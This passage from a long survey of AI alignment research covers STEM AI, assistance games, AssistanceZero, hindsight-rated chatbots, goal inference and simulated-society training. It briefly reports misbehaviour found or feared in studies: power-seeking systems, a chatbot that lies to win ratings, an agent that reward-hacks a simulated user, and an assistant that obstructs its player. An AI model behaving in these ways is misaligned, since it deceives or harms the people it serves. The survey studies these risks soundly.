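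Hubinger is not confident that the plan is safe. He expects the best possible solver of scientific problems would come into conflict with people, because some aims, such as getting more resources, help with almost any problem. The restriction and the checks are meant to keep such aims from developing. But a model that only considers engineering could still build a second model as part of its solution, and the second might consider people. Developers would therefore have to keep the model from running its own internal search for ways to reach goals, or make sure any such search ignored the later consequences of an answer. Hubinger thinks both might be easier if the system had no models of people, since modelling goal-directed beings may make a system more goal-directed itself.

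Hubinger is more optimistic about what the system could do. Protein folding and nanotechnology are scientific problems, and solving them could cure major diseases and create enormous wealth. But he compares 11 proposals, including one that would reward agents for cooperating with each other, and STEM AI is the only one whose product could not help with alignment research. Its safety would depend on never thinking about people, and nobody can work out how to align AI with people without thinking about them. He fears that the resulting technology might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers could direct the system towards work that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he is unsure how much this would help.

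### How knowledge of people gets back in

Keeping a system ignorant of people is difficult even if its developers choose its subjects carefully. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. They suggest that a system trained in an automatically generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human writing and video. By that standard, some human-like environments would teach a system little about people, since a simulated house need not have anyone living in it. But the worktops in a simulated kitchen are at a convenient height for people, and a capable learner could infer something about the people they were designed for.

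Supervision can also teach a system about people. In 2021 Garrabrant debated the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and they agreed that the type of feedback matters. If a program marks only a system's final answers in chemistry, the marks can contain very little information about people. But if chemists rate each step of its reasoning, the system also learns how chemists think and what they like to see. Supervisors want to examine the steps because dangerous reasoning may show up there before it affects the answer, but this closer supervision leaves the system less ignorant of people.

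Shah accepted this point but thought the task matters more than the feedback. Rating the steps might teach a physics system much more about people, but it would add almost nothing for a system that sells things, which has to learn about people anyway. Leaving the steps unrated is also risky, because the system has to find its own way of reasoning by trial and error, and people may be unable to follow it. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was greater. He wanted researchers to work on both, and thought they were neglecting the option of avoiding human models.

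A system that knows nothing about people also can't avoid harms it doesn't recognise. Suppose a company asks for the cheapest solvent that removes a certain paint. The system might know from chemistry and biology that one candidate causes birth defects, but it would have no reason to treat this as worse than an unpleasant colour unless its instructions covered birth defects. As Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, explicit instructions usually leave out some things people care about. The company's chemists would then have to catch the omission when they reviewed the result.

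Shah's strongest objection concerns systems far more capable than people, though he thought STEM AI might be the safer choice for a system only somewhat beyond human ability. If a much more powerful system had goals that extra resources would serve, it would have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and it might learn quickly. It would then understand people without any training in how to treat them. Garrabrant agreed that ignorance could only be a temporary measure, because human values have to come in at some point. Neither thought the plan likely to succeed, but Shah had more faith in the alternatives.

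### The mathematical systems of 2026

STEM AI also assumes that training on formal material can produce a very capable system. Shah accepted that this works for some problems, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He doubted that it would produce good scientific reasoning in general.

The leading mathematical systems of 2026 appear to be language models, not systems trained on formal material alone. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Willison's piece of the same title (2026) reports that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had used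 Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, heavily for almost a year. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the systems behind the recent advances as large language models.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how people use the systems, not what developers trained them on. It suggests that developers who wanted strong mathematical systems started from language, but it doesn't show that the models needed novels and advice columns to become good at mathematics.

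Such a model is close to the opposite of STEM AI. It has read a lot about people before it trains on mathematics, and that training can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The Navier–Stokes proof is also the kind of work for which an AI's ignorance of people would be least useful. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it, and one said that the paper "is not written for humans". They don't need to find it persuasive, because a program can check the Lean version and psychological insight can't affect the program's result. People only need to confirm that the theorem it checks is the one they wanted. No program can check a transport plan this way, so an inspector benefits much more there from knowing that the system can't exploit human weaknesses. But a system that plans transport has to know something about passengers.

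To test STEM AI properly, developers would have to start with an untrained network and keep human writing out of its training, rather than give an existing language model more mathematics. Shah expected learning to reason without human examples to be much harder than learning from them.

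## Learning what a person wants by working beside them

Any system that helps people has to find out what they want, and it can learn some of this by watching them. If a man walks past the stairs and waits for the lift, his choice suggests that he would rather not climb, perhaps because he has a bad knee or heavy shopping, even if he hasn't told anyone. A set of algebra problems provides no such evidence because there is nobody to watch. Several research groups have therefore trained assistants that share a simulated world with a person.

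### From watching to helping

Ordinary RL looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. In its basic form, IRL assumes that the person acts in the best possible way to get what they want.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone to make a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts her reward as its own will want coffee for itself. Its designers should instead give it the fixed aim of maximizing her reward, and let it learn what that reward is. Second, basic IRL assumes that she makes coffee efficiently, as if the robot weren't there. She would teach it more by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee.

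They proposed treating the situation as a game between a human H and a robot R, which researchers now call an assistance game:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. The value $\theta$, from the set $\Theta$, represents what the human wants, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward. $P_0$ gives the starting probabilities of states and values of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both receive the same reward, so she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants and it has a reason to learn.

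In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this, and had no other evidence of how strongly she preferred paperclips, would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she values both about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

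### Cake or curry

In a household example with invented numbers, Maria is about to make a cake or a curry, and her robot considers them equally likely. She takes butter from the fridge and leaves the oil on the shelf. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot can learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy, so the robot has to consider what Maria would have done for either dish.

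A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{Q(a,\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a',\theta)}}$$

where $Q(a,\theta)$ is how useful action $a$ is to someone with aim $\theta$. Suppose that butter is worth 2 and oil 0 for a cake. The chance that a cake-maker takes butter is then $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. If butter is worth 0 and oil 1 for a curry, the chance that a curry-maker takes butter is $1/(1+e)$, or 0.27. Bayes' rule combines these with the robot's starting belief:

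$$P(\text{cake} \mid \text{butter}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77$$

The robot can now start on the likelier dish or ask Maria which one she wants. Starting on the right dish earns 10 points and starting on the wrong one loses 5. Asking loses 2 points because it interrupts Maria, but the robot then starts on the right dish, so asking earns 8 overall. If $p$ is the chance of a cake, starting on the cake earns $10p - 5(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds 8 once $p$ is above about 0.87. Suppose Maria then gets out the kitchen scales, and that this is as strong a sign of a cake as the butter was.

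| What the robot has seen | Chance of cake | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 2.5 | 8 |
| Butter | 77% | 6.5 | 8 |
| Butter and scales | 91% | 8.7 | 8 |

If the robot has seen only the butter, it should ask, but once it has seen the scales, it should heat the oven without asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues add that acting can also bring information, because people correct mistakes. If Maria would say "no, curry" and the false start lost her only 3 points in all, acting after seeing only the butter would be worth about 9.3 points, and the robot shouldn't ask.

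### A wrong idea of the person

All of this depends on the robot's assumptions about how Maria behaves. Suppose she fries her curries in butter, as her mother did, and weighs her rice. The robot thinks both actions are unlikely for a curry, so it becomes 91% sure she is making a cake and heats the oven. A third action misread in the same way would make it 97% sure, so watching her for longer makes the robot more confident in its mistake. The robot can also misread someone who lacks information, since a person who opens an empty cupboard may only have forgotten where the rice is.

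Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem goes deeper than a few odd habits. They divide a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into what she does, mistakes included. Her behaviour is then

$$\pi = p(R)$$

A robot that could predict everything Maria does would know $\pi$, but it couldn't recover $R$, because many pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same behaviour. She might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does. She might want nothing and act purely from habit. Or she might always do the worst thing by her own standards, and so want the opposite of what she appears to want.

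Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't dismiss absurd explanations like these in the usual scientific way, by preferring simpler ones. A realistic account of human biases is long, whereas each of the absurd accounts is barely longer than a plain description of the behaviour. Reversing both a sensible reward and its planner also gives an account about as simple as the original, with the opposite values. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". But it strongly supports the conclusion that designers have to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which they can't get from observation alone.

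People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. A pre-trained language model has probably learned many of these assumptions from text, so it may start with a better idea of what Maria wants than a robot that has only watched her cook.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very small errors in a model of a person can lead to very large errors in the reward inferred from that person's behavior. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found equally bad worst cases, but also conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. In its experiments with several human biases, the inferred reward consistently improved as the human model did. Better models of people are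 therefore worth having, although they don't guarantee an accurate reward in every case.

Another approach is to help a person without guessing what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly her influence over what happens next. It tests them in a small grid world and in Overcooked, a cooking game. An assistant trained this way could clear Maria's worktop without knowing what she planned to make, but it would be less useful when she needed particular ingredients.

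What a person wants can also change, but the assistance game treats $\theta$ as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people who come to enjoy a task more by doing it. An assistant can then influence what they want, and telling it to maximize their reward doesn't settle which of their wants should count. If only the original ones count, the assistant has a reason to keep people from discovering new tastes. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) proposes an extended version of the game for conversations, because existing versions can't represent the open-ended, changing wishes people bring to language models.

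### An assistant for building houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. A player and an assistant build a house together by placing and breaking blocks in a small three-dimensional grid, but only the player can see the plan. They gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one.

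Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard RL method, proximal policy optimization. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then developed an algorithm, AssistanceZero, that separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It trains one neural network to estimate four things:

- which actions are promising for the assistant
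- how much reward is still to come
- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the player will do next

Before each move, the assistant searches through possible futures. It tries a promising action, draws a likely response from its predictions of the player, estimates the reward and continues from there. It estimates the reward for a step by averaging over the possible houses:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h)$$

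where $\hat{p}(\theta \mid h)$ is the probability it gives to house $\theta$ after the history $h$. If the assistant is 80% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it there is worth $0.8 - 0.2$, or 0.6 points. At 40% the value is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait or to dig the foundations, which hardly depend on the details of the house. After a batch of play, the training corrects the network's predictions using the real plan and the player's actual moves, and makes it more likely to choose the actions that the search preferred.

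The search is only an approximation, and the game is too large to solve exactly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, even in a repeated version of the assistance game no efficient learning method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible joint reward in the long run.

Training takes far more games than real people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated players. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, and compared eight models of a player. Two models learned to earn as much reward as possible. These rational players had finished almost every house after ten minutes, when real people had completed 80%, and they predicted people's actions very poorly. Assistants trained with them also performed worst when paired with the other player models. This result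 is practical evidence for the objection about wrong human models. Players that only imitated the recordings were too slow, with at most 41% complete after ten minutes. The best model combined imitation with planning and reached 75%.

The next table shows how much each kind of assistant helped this combined player, which completed about 90% of the house in every case.

| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
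|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the player would do | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained by AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an experienced human player. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too tall and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

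The imitator was a weak baseline because it had only nine recorded sessions with a human assistant to learn from. The participants were also copying a plan the researchers had given them, whereas someone designing her own house may not know how high she wants the walls until she sees them. Still, the experiment shows that practice with a sufficiently realistic simulated player can teach an assistant to infer a real person's goal, at least when the goal is to build a small house.

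The assistant's incentive to help came from the reward. In an early attempt, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed correctly itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead, even if it understood what she wanted.

### People who judge the agent's progress

The Minecraft game could reward correct blocks automatically, but most everyday requests have no plan to check against. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind instead used people's judgments to train agents in a simulated playroom. One player gives instructions or asks questions, and another carries out the instructions or answers the questions.

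The agents first learned by imitating recordings of two people playing together. People then gave instructions to the agents, and raters watched the recordings and marked each moment when an agent made progress or a mistake. They might mark it up for picking up the tissue roll it had been told to put in the bath, and down for dropping the roll on the floor. The raters made about 5.1 million marks, and the researchers used these to train a reward model, $U$, that estimates how well things are going. The reward for each step was the change in that estimate:

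$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$. Further training with this reward produced agents that succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people, or just over nine tenths of the human success rate.

Abramson and colleagues also trained agents with programmed rewards on six simple tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. These agents did well on those tasks but struggled with people's ordinary requests. A human-like environment was evidently not enough to prepare agents for such requests when a program supplied the rewards.

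The method had its own limits. During RL, the agents received recorded instructions, so nobody could answer if they asked what an instruction meant. The raters also judged progress from moment to moment, which could discourage agents from taking necessary steps that looked like setbacks. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, describes a general-purpose agent from DeepMind's later work on virtual worlds.

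### Rating advice after seeing the result

Immediate judgments of advice are especially unreliable, because the value of advice depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot falsely tells him that a cheap one has it. He may give the chatbot five stars before the television arrives. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for giving customers false hopes.

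In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose delaying the rating through a method they call hindsight simulation. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. A judge then rates the service. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot claimed, so a lie doesn't improve the outcome. Another language model acted as both customer and judge during training, and real people took part only in the final test.

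In that test, 200 people received a shopping requirement and questioned a chatbot trained with either immediate or hindsight ratings. They rated it from 1 to 5 straight after deciding, and again after those who bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Liang and colleagues scored the true benefit separately, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when £400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

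| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, although one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Satisfaction with that chatbot fell by 1.09 points once participants learned the outcome, while satisfaction with the other hardly changed. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can train a system to please people in ways that harm them. But hindsight ratings reflect only the consequences that the simulation includes, so a television that meets the requirement but breaks after a year would still earn a good rating.

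### How well current models infer aims

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can identify the goal of a plan from a list of possible goals and some of the plan's actions. The problems involve stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and operating dock robots. The paper compares the models with a planning-based method that works out which steps each goal requires and counts how many of those steps appear in the observed actions. An answer counts as correct if the true goal is ranked most likely, even if it ties with others.

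| Share of actions shown | Planning-based method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, looks best with little evidence partly because it hedged. With 10% of the actions, it named an average of 4.9 goals out of about 14, while the planning-based method named 1.3. Its result with all the actions is more impressive, because by then it usually named only one goal. GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, improved but still missed the goal in about a fifth of the complete plans. Every action in these problems was a step towards the goal, so the test leaves out the mistakes and odd habits that make people's goals hard to infer.

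*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) used 300 scenarios in which a person searches an apartment for objects. It combined a language model with inverse planning, which compares how likely the person's actions would be under each possible goal. The combination was more accurate overall than the other text-based systems tested, including GPT-4 alone.

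When a person's actions leave their aim unclear, an assistant also has to judge whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model list several things a user might want, simulate the answers to possible questions, and ask only when the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. In a household planning test, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it used about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, even when asking would have helped. The users in these tests were also language models, and how closely such users resemble real ones is a separate problem.

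Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the user's patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant for users who may leave at any moment, on the theory that it will learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

Training an assistant to ask questions can also go wrong. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent earned rewards for getting information from a simulated user with hidden instructions. It learned to keep asking whether the user would like to add anything, because the simulated user answered every vague question by revealing the next detail. This was reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The habit didn't work in harder cases that needed precise questions. The researchers then trained the agent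 with a stricter simulated user.

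## Learning social norms from simulated societies

Suppose Maria's robot has worked out that she wants a curry. It may still not know that her neighbours would object to the extractor fan at midnight, or that guests at her table wait for the oldest person to start eating. Norms like these are standards of conduct that a group shares and enforces. A robot can't learn them all by inferring one person's aims.

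People learn many norms by taking part. A boy takes the last dumpling, his aunt goes quiet, his cousin kicks him under the table, and next time he offers it round first. Nobody told him the rule, but he learned it from their reactions. A language model has only read about such scenes. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing practice. They built a society of language models, recorded the models' conversations and trained another model on the record, a method they called Stable Alignment.

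### A hundred agents and a cash register

The society was a ten-by-ten grid with one agent on each square. The researchers ran three versions. In two of them, different releases of OpenAI's GPT-3 played all the agents, and in the third GPT-4 did. The agents discussed 9,662 questions from a collection that the AI company Anthropic had published. These were questions likely to cause concern, such as how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. Each discussion had three steps:

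1. One agent looked up its answer to the most similar question it had met before, and drafted a new answer consistent with it.
2. Some of the other agents read the draft. Each rated it from 1 to 7 for how well it fitted shared social values, gave a reason, and also rated how much it would like to go on talking to the author.
3. The first agent revised its draft in the light of these comments and stored the new version in its memory, where it would influence later answers.

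ChatGPT acted as an observer with no memory and rated the answers before and after revision. The simulation ended when the ratings stopped improving.

Each discussion produced several differently rated answers to one question, written criticisms, and a draft paired with its revision. Liu and colleagues turned these into about 169,000 examples and used them to train Alpaca, a version of Meta's small LLaMA model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They kept LLaMA out of the society so that it would not learn from its own output.

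Training had three stages. In the first, imitation, the model saw a question with one highly rated answer and three worse ones, and learned to favour the best. In the second, self-criticism, it saw a question with an answer and learned to write the other agents' comments. In the third, realignment, it saw a question with a bad answer and learned to criticise that answer and write a better one.

The first and third stages minimise

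$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_i \max\left(J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\ 0\right)$$

where $J_{\text{best}}$ is the model's error in predicting the best answer, $J_i$ is its error on a worse answer, and $r_{\text{best}}$ and $r_i$ are their ratings. $M$ is a constant, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.2, is the weight of the penalty. Suppose $M$ is 0.5 and the best answer has a rating of 7. For an answer rated 3, the penalty disappears only when the model's error on it exceeds its error on the best answer by 2. For an answer rated 6, a difference of 0.5 is enough. The model therefore learns to avoid terrible answers more strongly than mediocre ones.

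### What the scores showed

Liu and colleagues used six tests. In the first, people rated answers to 200 questions from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted social values. The second added a bad answer to each of those questions to see whether the model would go along with it. Moral Stories, MIC and ETHICS measured how often a model preferred an acceptable action or reply to an unacceptable one, and TruthfulQA measured how often it preferred the truth to misinformation.

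| Model | Rated answers | With bad answer attached | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4.34 | 3.28 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alpaca, imitating good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| TRLX | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Chain-of-Hindsight | 6.13 | 5.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
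| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

TRLX is an open-source version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other three named methods learn from feedback in words, from pairs of answers, or from rankings.

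The scores are out of date, since they describe a small model from 2023. The comparisons between methods are still instructive, but their scope is narrower than the paper's title suggests. All the rival methods trained on data from the same simulated society, so the table shows which method used that data best. It doesn't show whether a society produces better data than a single model. Liu and colleagues report that data from interacting agents led to faster learning and better answers than data from agents without memories, but this was a small part of the study.

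The largest gain is on the second test, where leaving out the realignment stage lowered the score from 8.23 to 6.59. That stage trains the model on questions with bad answers attached, which is almost exactly what the test contains, so the gain, though real, may be weak evidence of how the model handles other attempts to mislead it. The improvements on Moral Stories and MIC are better evidence of general learning, because the simulated discussions did not cover their topics. On those tests, though, the model only had to prefer one text to another.

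Later work has moved from discussing conduct to acting, often with RL.

### Games with a second score

Simulated agents can discuss a cash register without anyone losing money, but in text adventure games, actions at least have consequences. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morally significant actions available to players in 25 of these games, such as stealing or hurting someone. The games often award points for such acts or ignore them, so an agent that learns only from points has no reason to avoid them.

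Their remedy was an artificial conscience, a language model trained to recognise immoral actions. If $Q(a)$ is the agent's estimate of how many points action $a$ will bring, the agent chooses by

$$Q'(a) = Q(a) - c \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

where $f(a)$ is the conscience's estimate of how immoral the action is, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the last term subtracts a penalty $c$ whenever the estimate exceeds it. If robbing a shopkeeper promises 8 points and the penalty is 10, the robbery is worth −2 and the agent does better to walk past. The conscience reduced immoral conduct without reducing progress in the games, though agents of the time completed only a small part of most of them.

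MACHIAVELLI, which Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), applies the idea to 134 interactive stories with more than half a million scenes. Its labels cover harm, deception and the pursuit of power. The researchers found some tension between collecting rewards and behaving ethically. They reduced it by instructing agents to act morally or by adding an "artificial conscience" that discourages harmful actions.

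The Jiminy Cricket agent uses separate parts of its program to detect wrongdoing and to avoid it. The classifier detects the robbery, and the constant $c$ determines how much that affects the agent's choice of action. If a designer set $c$ to zero, the classifier would detect the robbery just as well, but the agent would still commit it.

### Rewards written from moral theories

Labelling every scene takes a lot of work. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead wrote moral rules directly into the reward for a simple game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect (betray the other player). The table shows the model's points and the two players' total for one round.

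| What happens | Model's points | Both players' points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Model cooperates, opponent defects | 0 | 4 |
| Model defects, opponent cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

The first column of numbers gives a selfish agent's reward. Defecting earns the agent one more point that round than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. The second column gives the utilitarian reward, named after the theory that right actions produce the most total welfare. Under this reward, cooperating always earns two more points than defecting, even against an opponent who keeps betraying the model. The deontological reward, based on the view that morality consists in following duties, is a fixed penalty if the model defects against someone who cooperated in the previous round, and zero for every other permitted move. The model therefore gets the same reward after a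 betrayal whether it forgives or retaliates.

Tennant and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, to keep the model from relying on what it had read about prisoner's dilemmas. Its opponent was either another learning model or a program that copied the model's last move. They asked the model which action would earn the most points, but the moral rewards sometimes favoured the other one.

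The model learned the moral strategies. It could also unlearn a selfish one when the researchers rewarded it for its own points in the first half of training and then switched to a moral reward. Some of the strategies carried over to several other games defined by a table of payoffs. This is better evidence than a high score on the training game, but the new games are still much more like the training game than like a quarrel between colleagues.

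Moral training may also have a drawback. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites work in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models easier for selfish opponents to exploit. The utilitarian column shows how this can happen.

Other researchers have pursued the same goal with different methods. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish player and a morally motivated one would do in a version of the dilemma where the players take turns, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate one or the other. *MoralReason* (2025) uses RL to train models to reason about written scenarios, instead of games, according to a chosen moral theory. It reports that the training carried over to scenarios the models had not seen. In all of these studies, the researchers chose the theory rather than letting the agents help decide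 what was right.

### Training for social success

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a setting closer to ordinary social life. Their environment, SOTOPIA, gives two agents characters and private goals, such as persuading a flatmate to take the smaller bedroom, and lets them talk. GPT-4o then scores each agent on how far it achieved its goal and on six other measures, including its relationship with the other agent, what it learned, and whether it kept secrets and followed social rules.

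A single score for a conversation of twenty turns tells an agent little about which remarks helped. Yu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read the finished conversation and give each remark a share of the credit. The reward for remark $t$ is

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the score for the whole conversation and $A_t$, between 0 and 1, is the remark's contribution. If the conversation scores 8, asking why the flatmate wants the bigger room might get a share of 0.75 and a reward of 6, while a comment about the weather gets 0.25 and a reward of 2. The researchers did this for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, put the three rewards on a common scale and averaged them. A second model learned to predict the result from the conversation so far, and its predictions served as the reward in RL.

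The training helped only when GPT-4o judged each remark in hindsight, after seeing what came next. The agent trained this way scored 7.81 for achieving its goals. Without hindsight, it scored 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. Liang and colleagues found something similar with shopping advice.

The researchers also had people score the agents. These results are for 14 difficult scenarios.

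| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| RL for the goal alone | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| RL for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human ratings showed about half the improvement over the earlier method that GPT-4o's ratings did. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised human ratings by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o's. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent learned more than how to please its judge, since the gains held up with five different judges and five different conversation partners. But these were all language models, which may share preferences that people don't have. The trained agent's remarks were also about twice as long as the imitator's (77 words compared with 37), which could have raised some judges' scores more than others'.

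The results on norms are less encouraging. Across all 90 scenarios, the average score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 with imitation to −0.61 after RL, on a scale from 0 (no secret revealed) down to −10. The score for following social rules barely changed, from −0.06 to −0.08. Neither score counted towards the reward. Meanwhile, the agent got better at achieving its goals and at gaining money or other material benefits. Its accuracy on common-sense moral questions was 86% both before and after RL, so it hadn't lost the moral knowledge that the test measures. The drop in the secrets score is small, but it shows that practising social interaction doesn't automatically teach an agent to keep secrets.

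### Absorbing values and reading a group

In all these methods, researchers choose the values before training and try to fix them in the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats norms as static. But an assistant might work in the morning for a firm where everyone uses first names, and in the afternoon for one where that would be rude. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) use the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out, from interaction alone, which norms a particular group enforces.

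The researchers tested it by sending a newcomer into a small community with a secret rule. The newcomer, a small Gemma 3 model, had to answer hard multiple-choice questions. If its messages obeyed the rule, two GPT-5-nano agents shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. Otherwise they replied "No response." The researchers wrote 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a smiley or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that no model could know them from its training. At first the newcomer mostly watched the others talk, and later it mostly took part.

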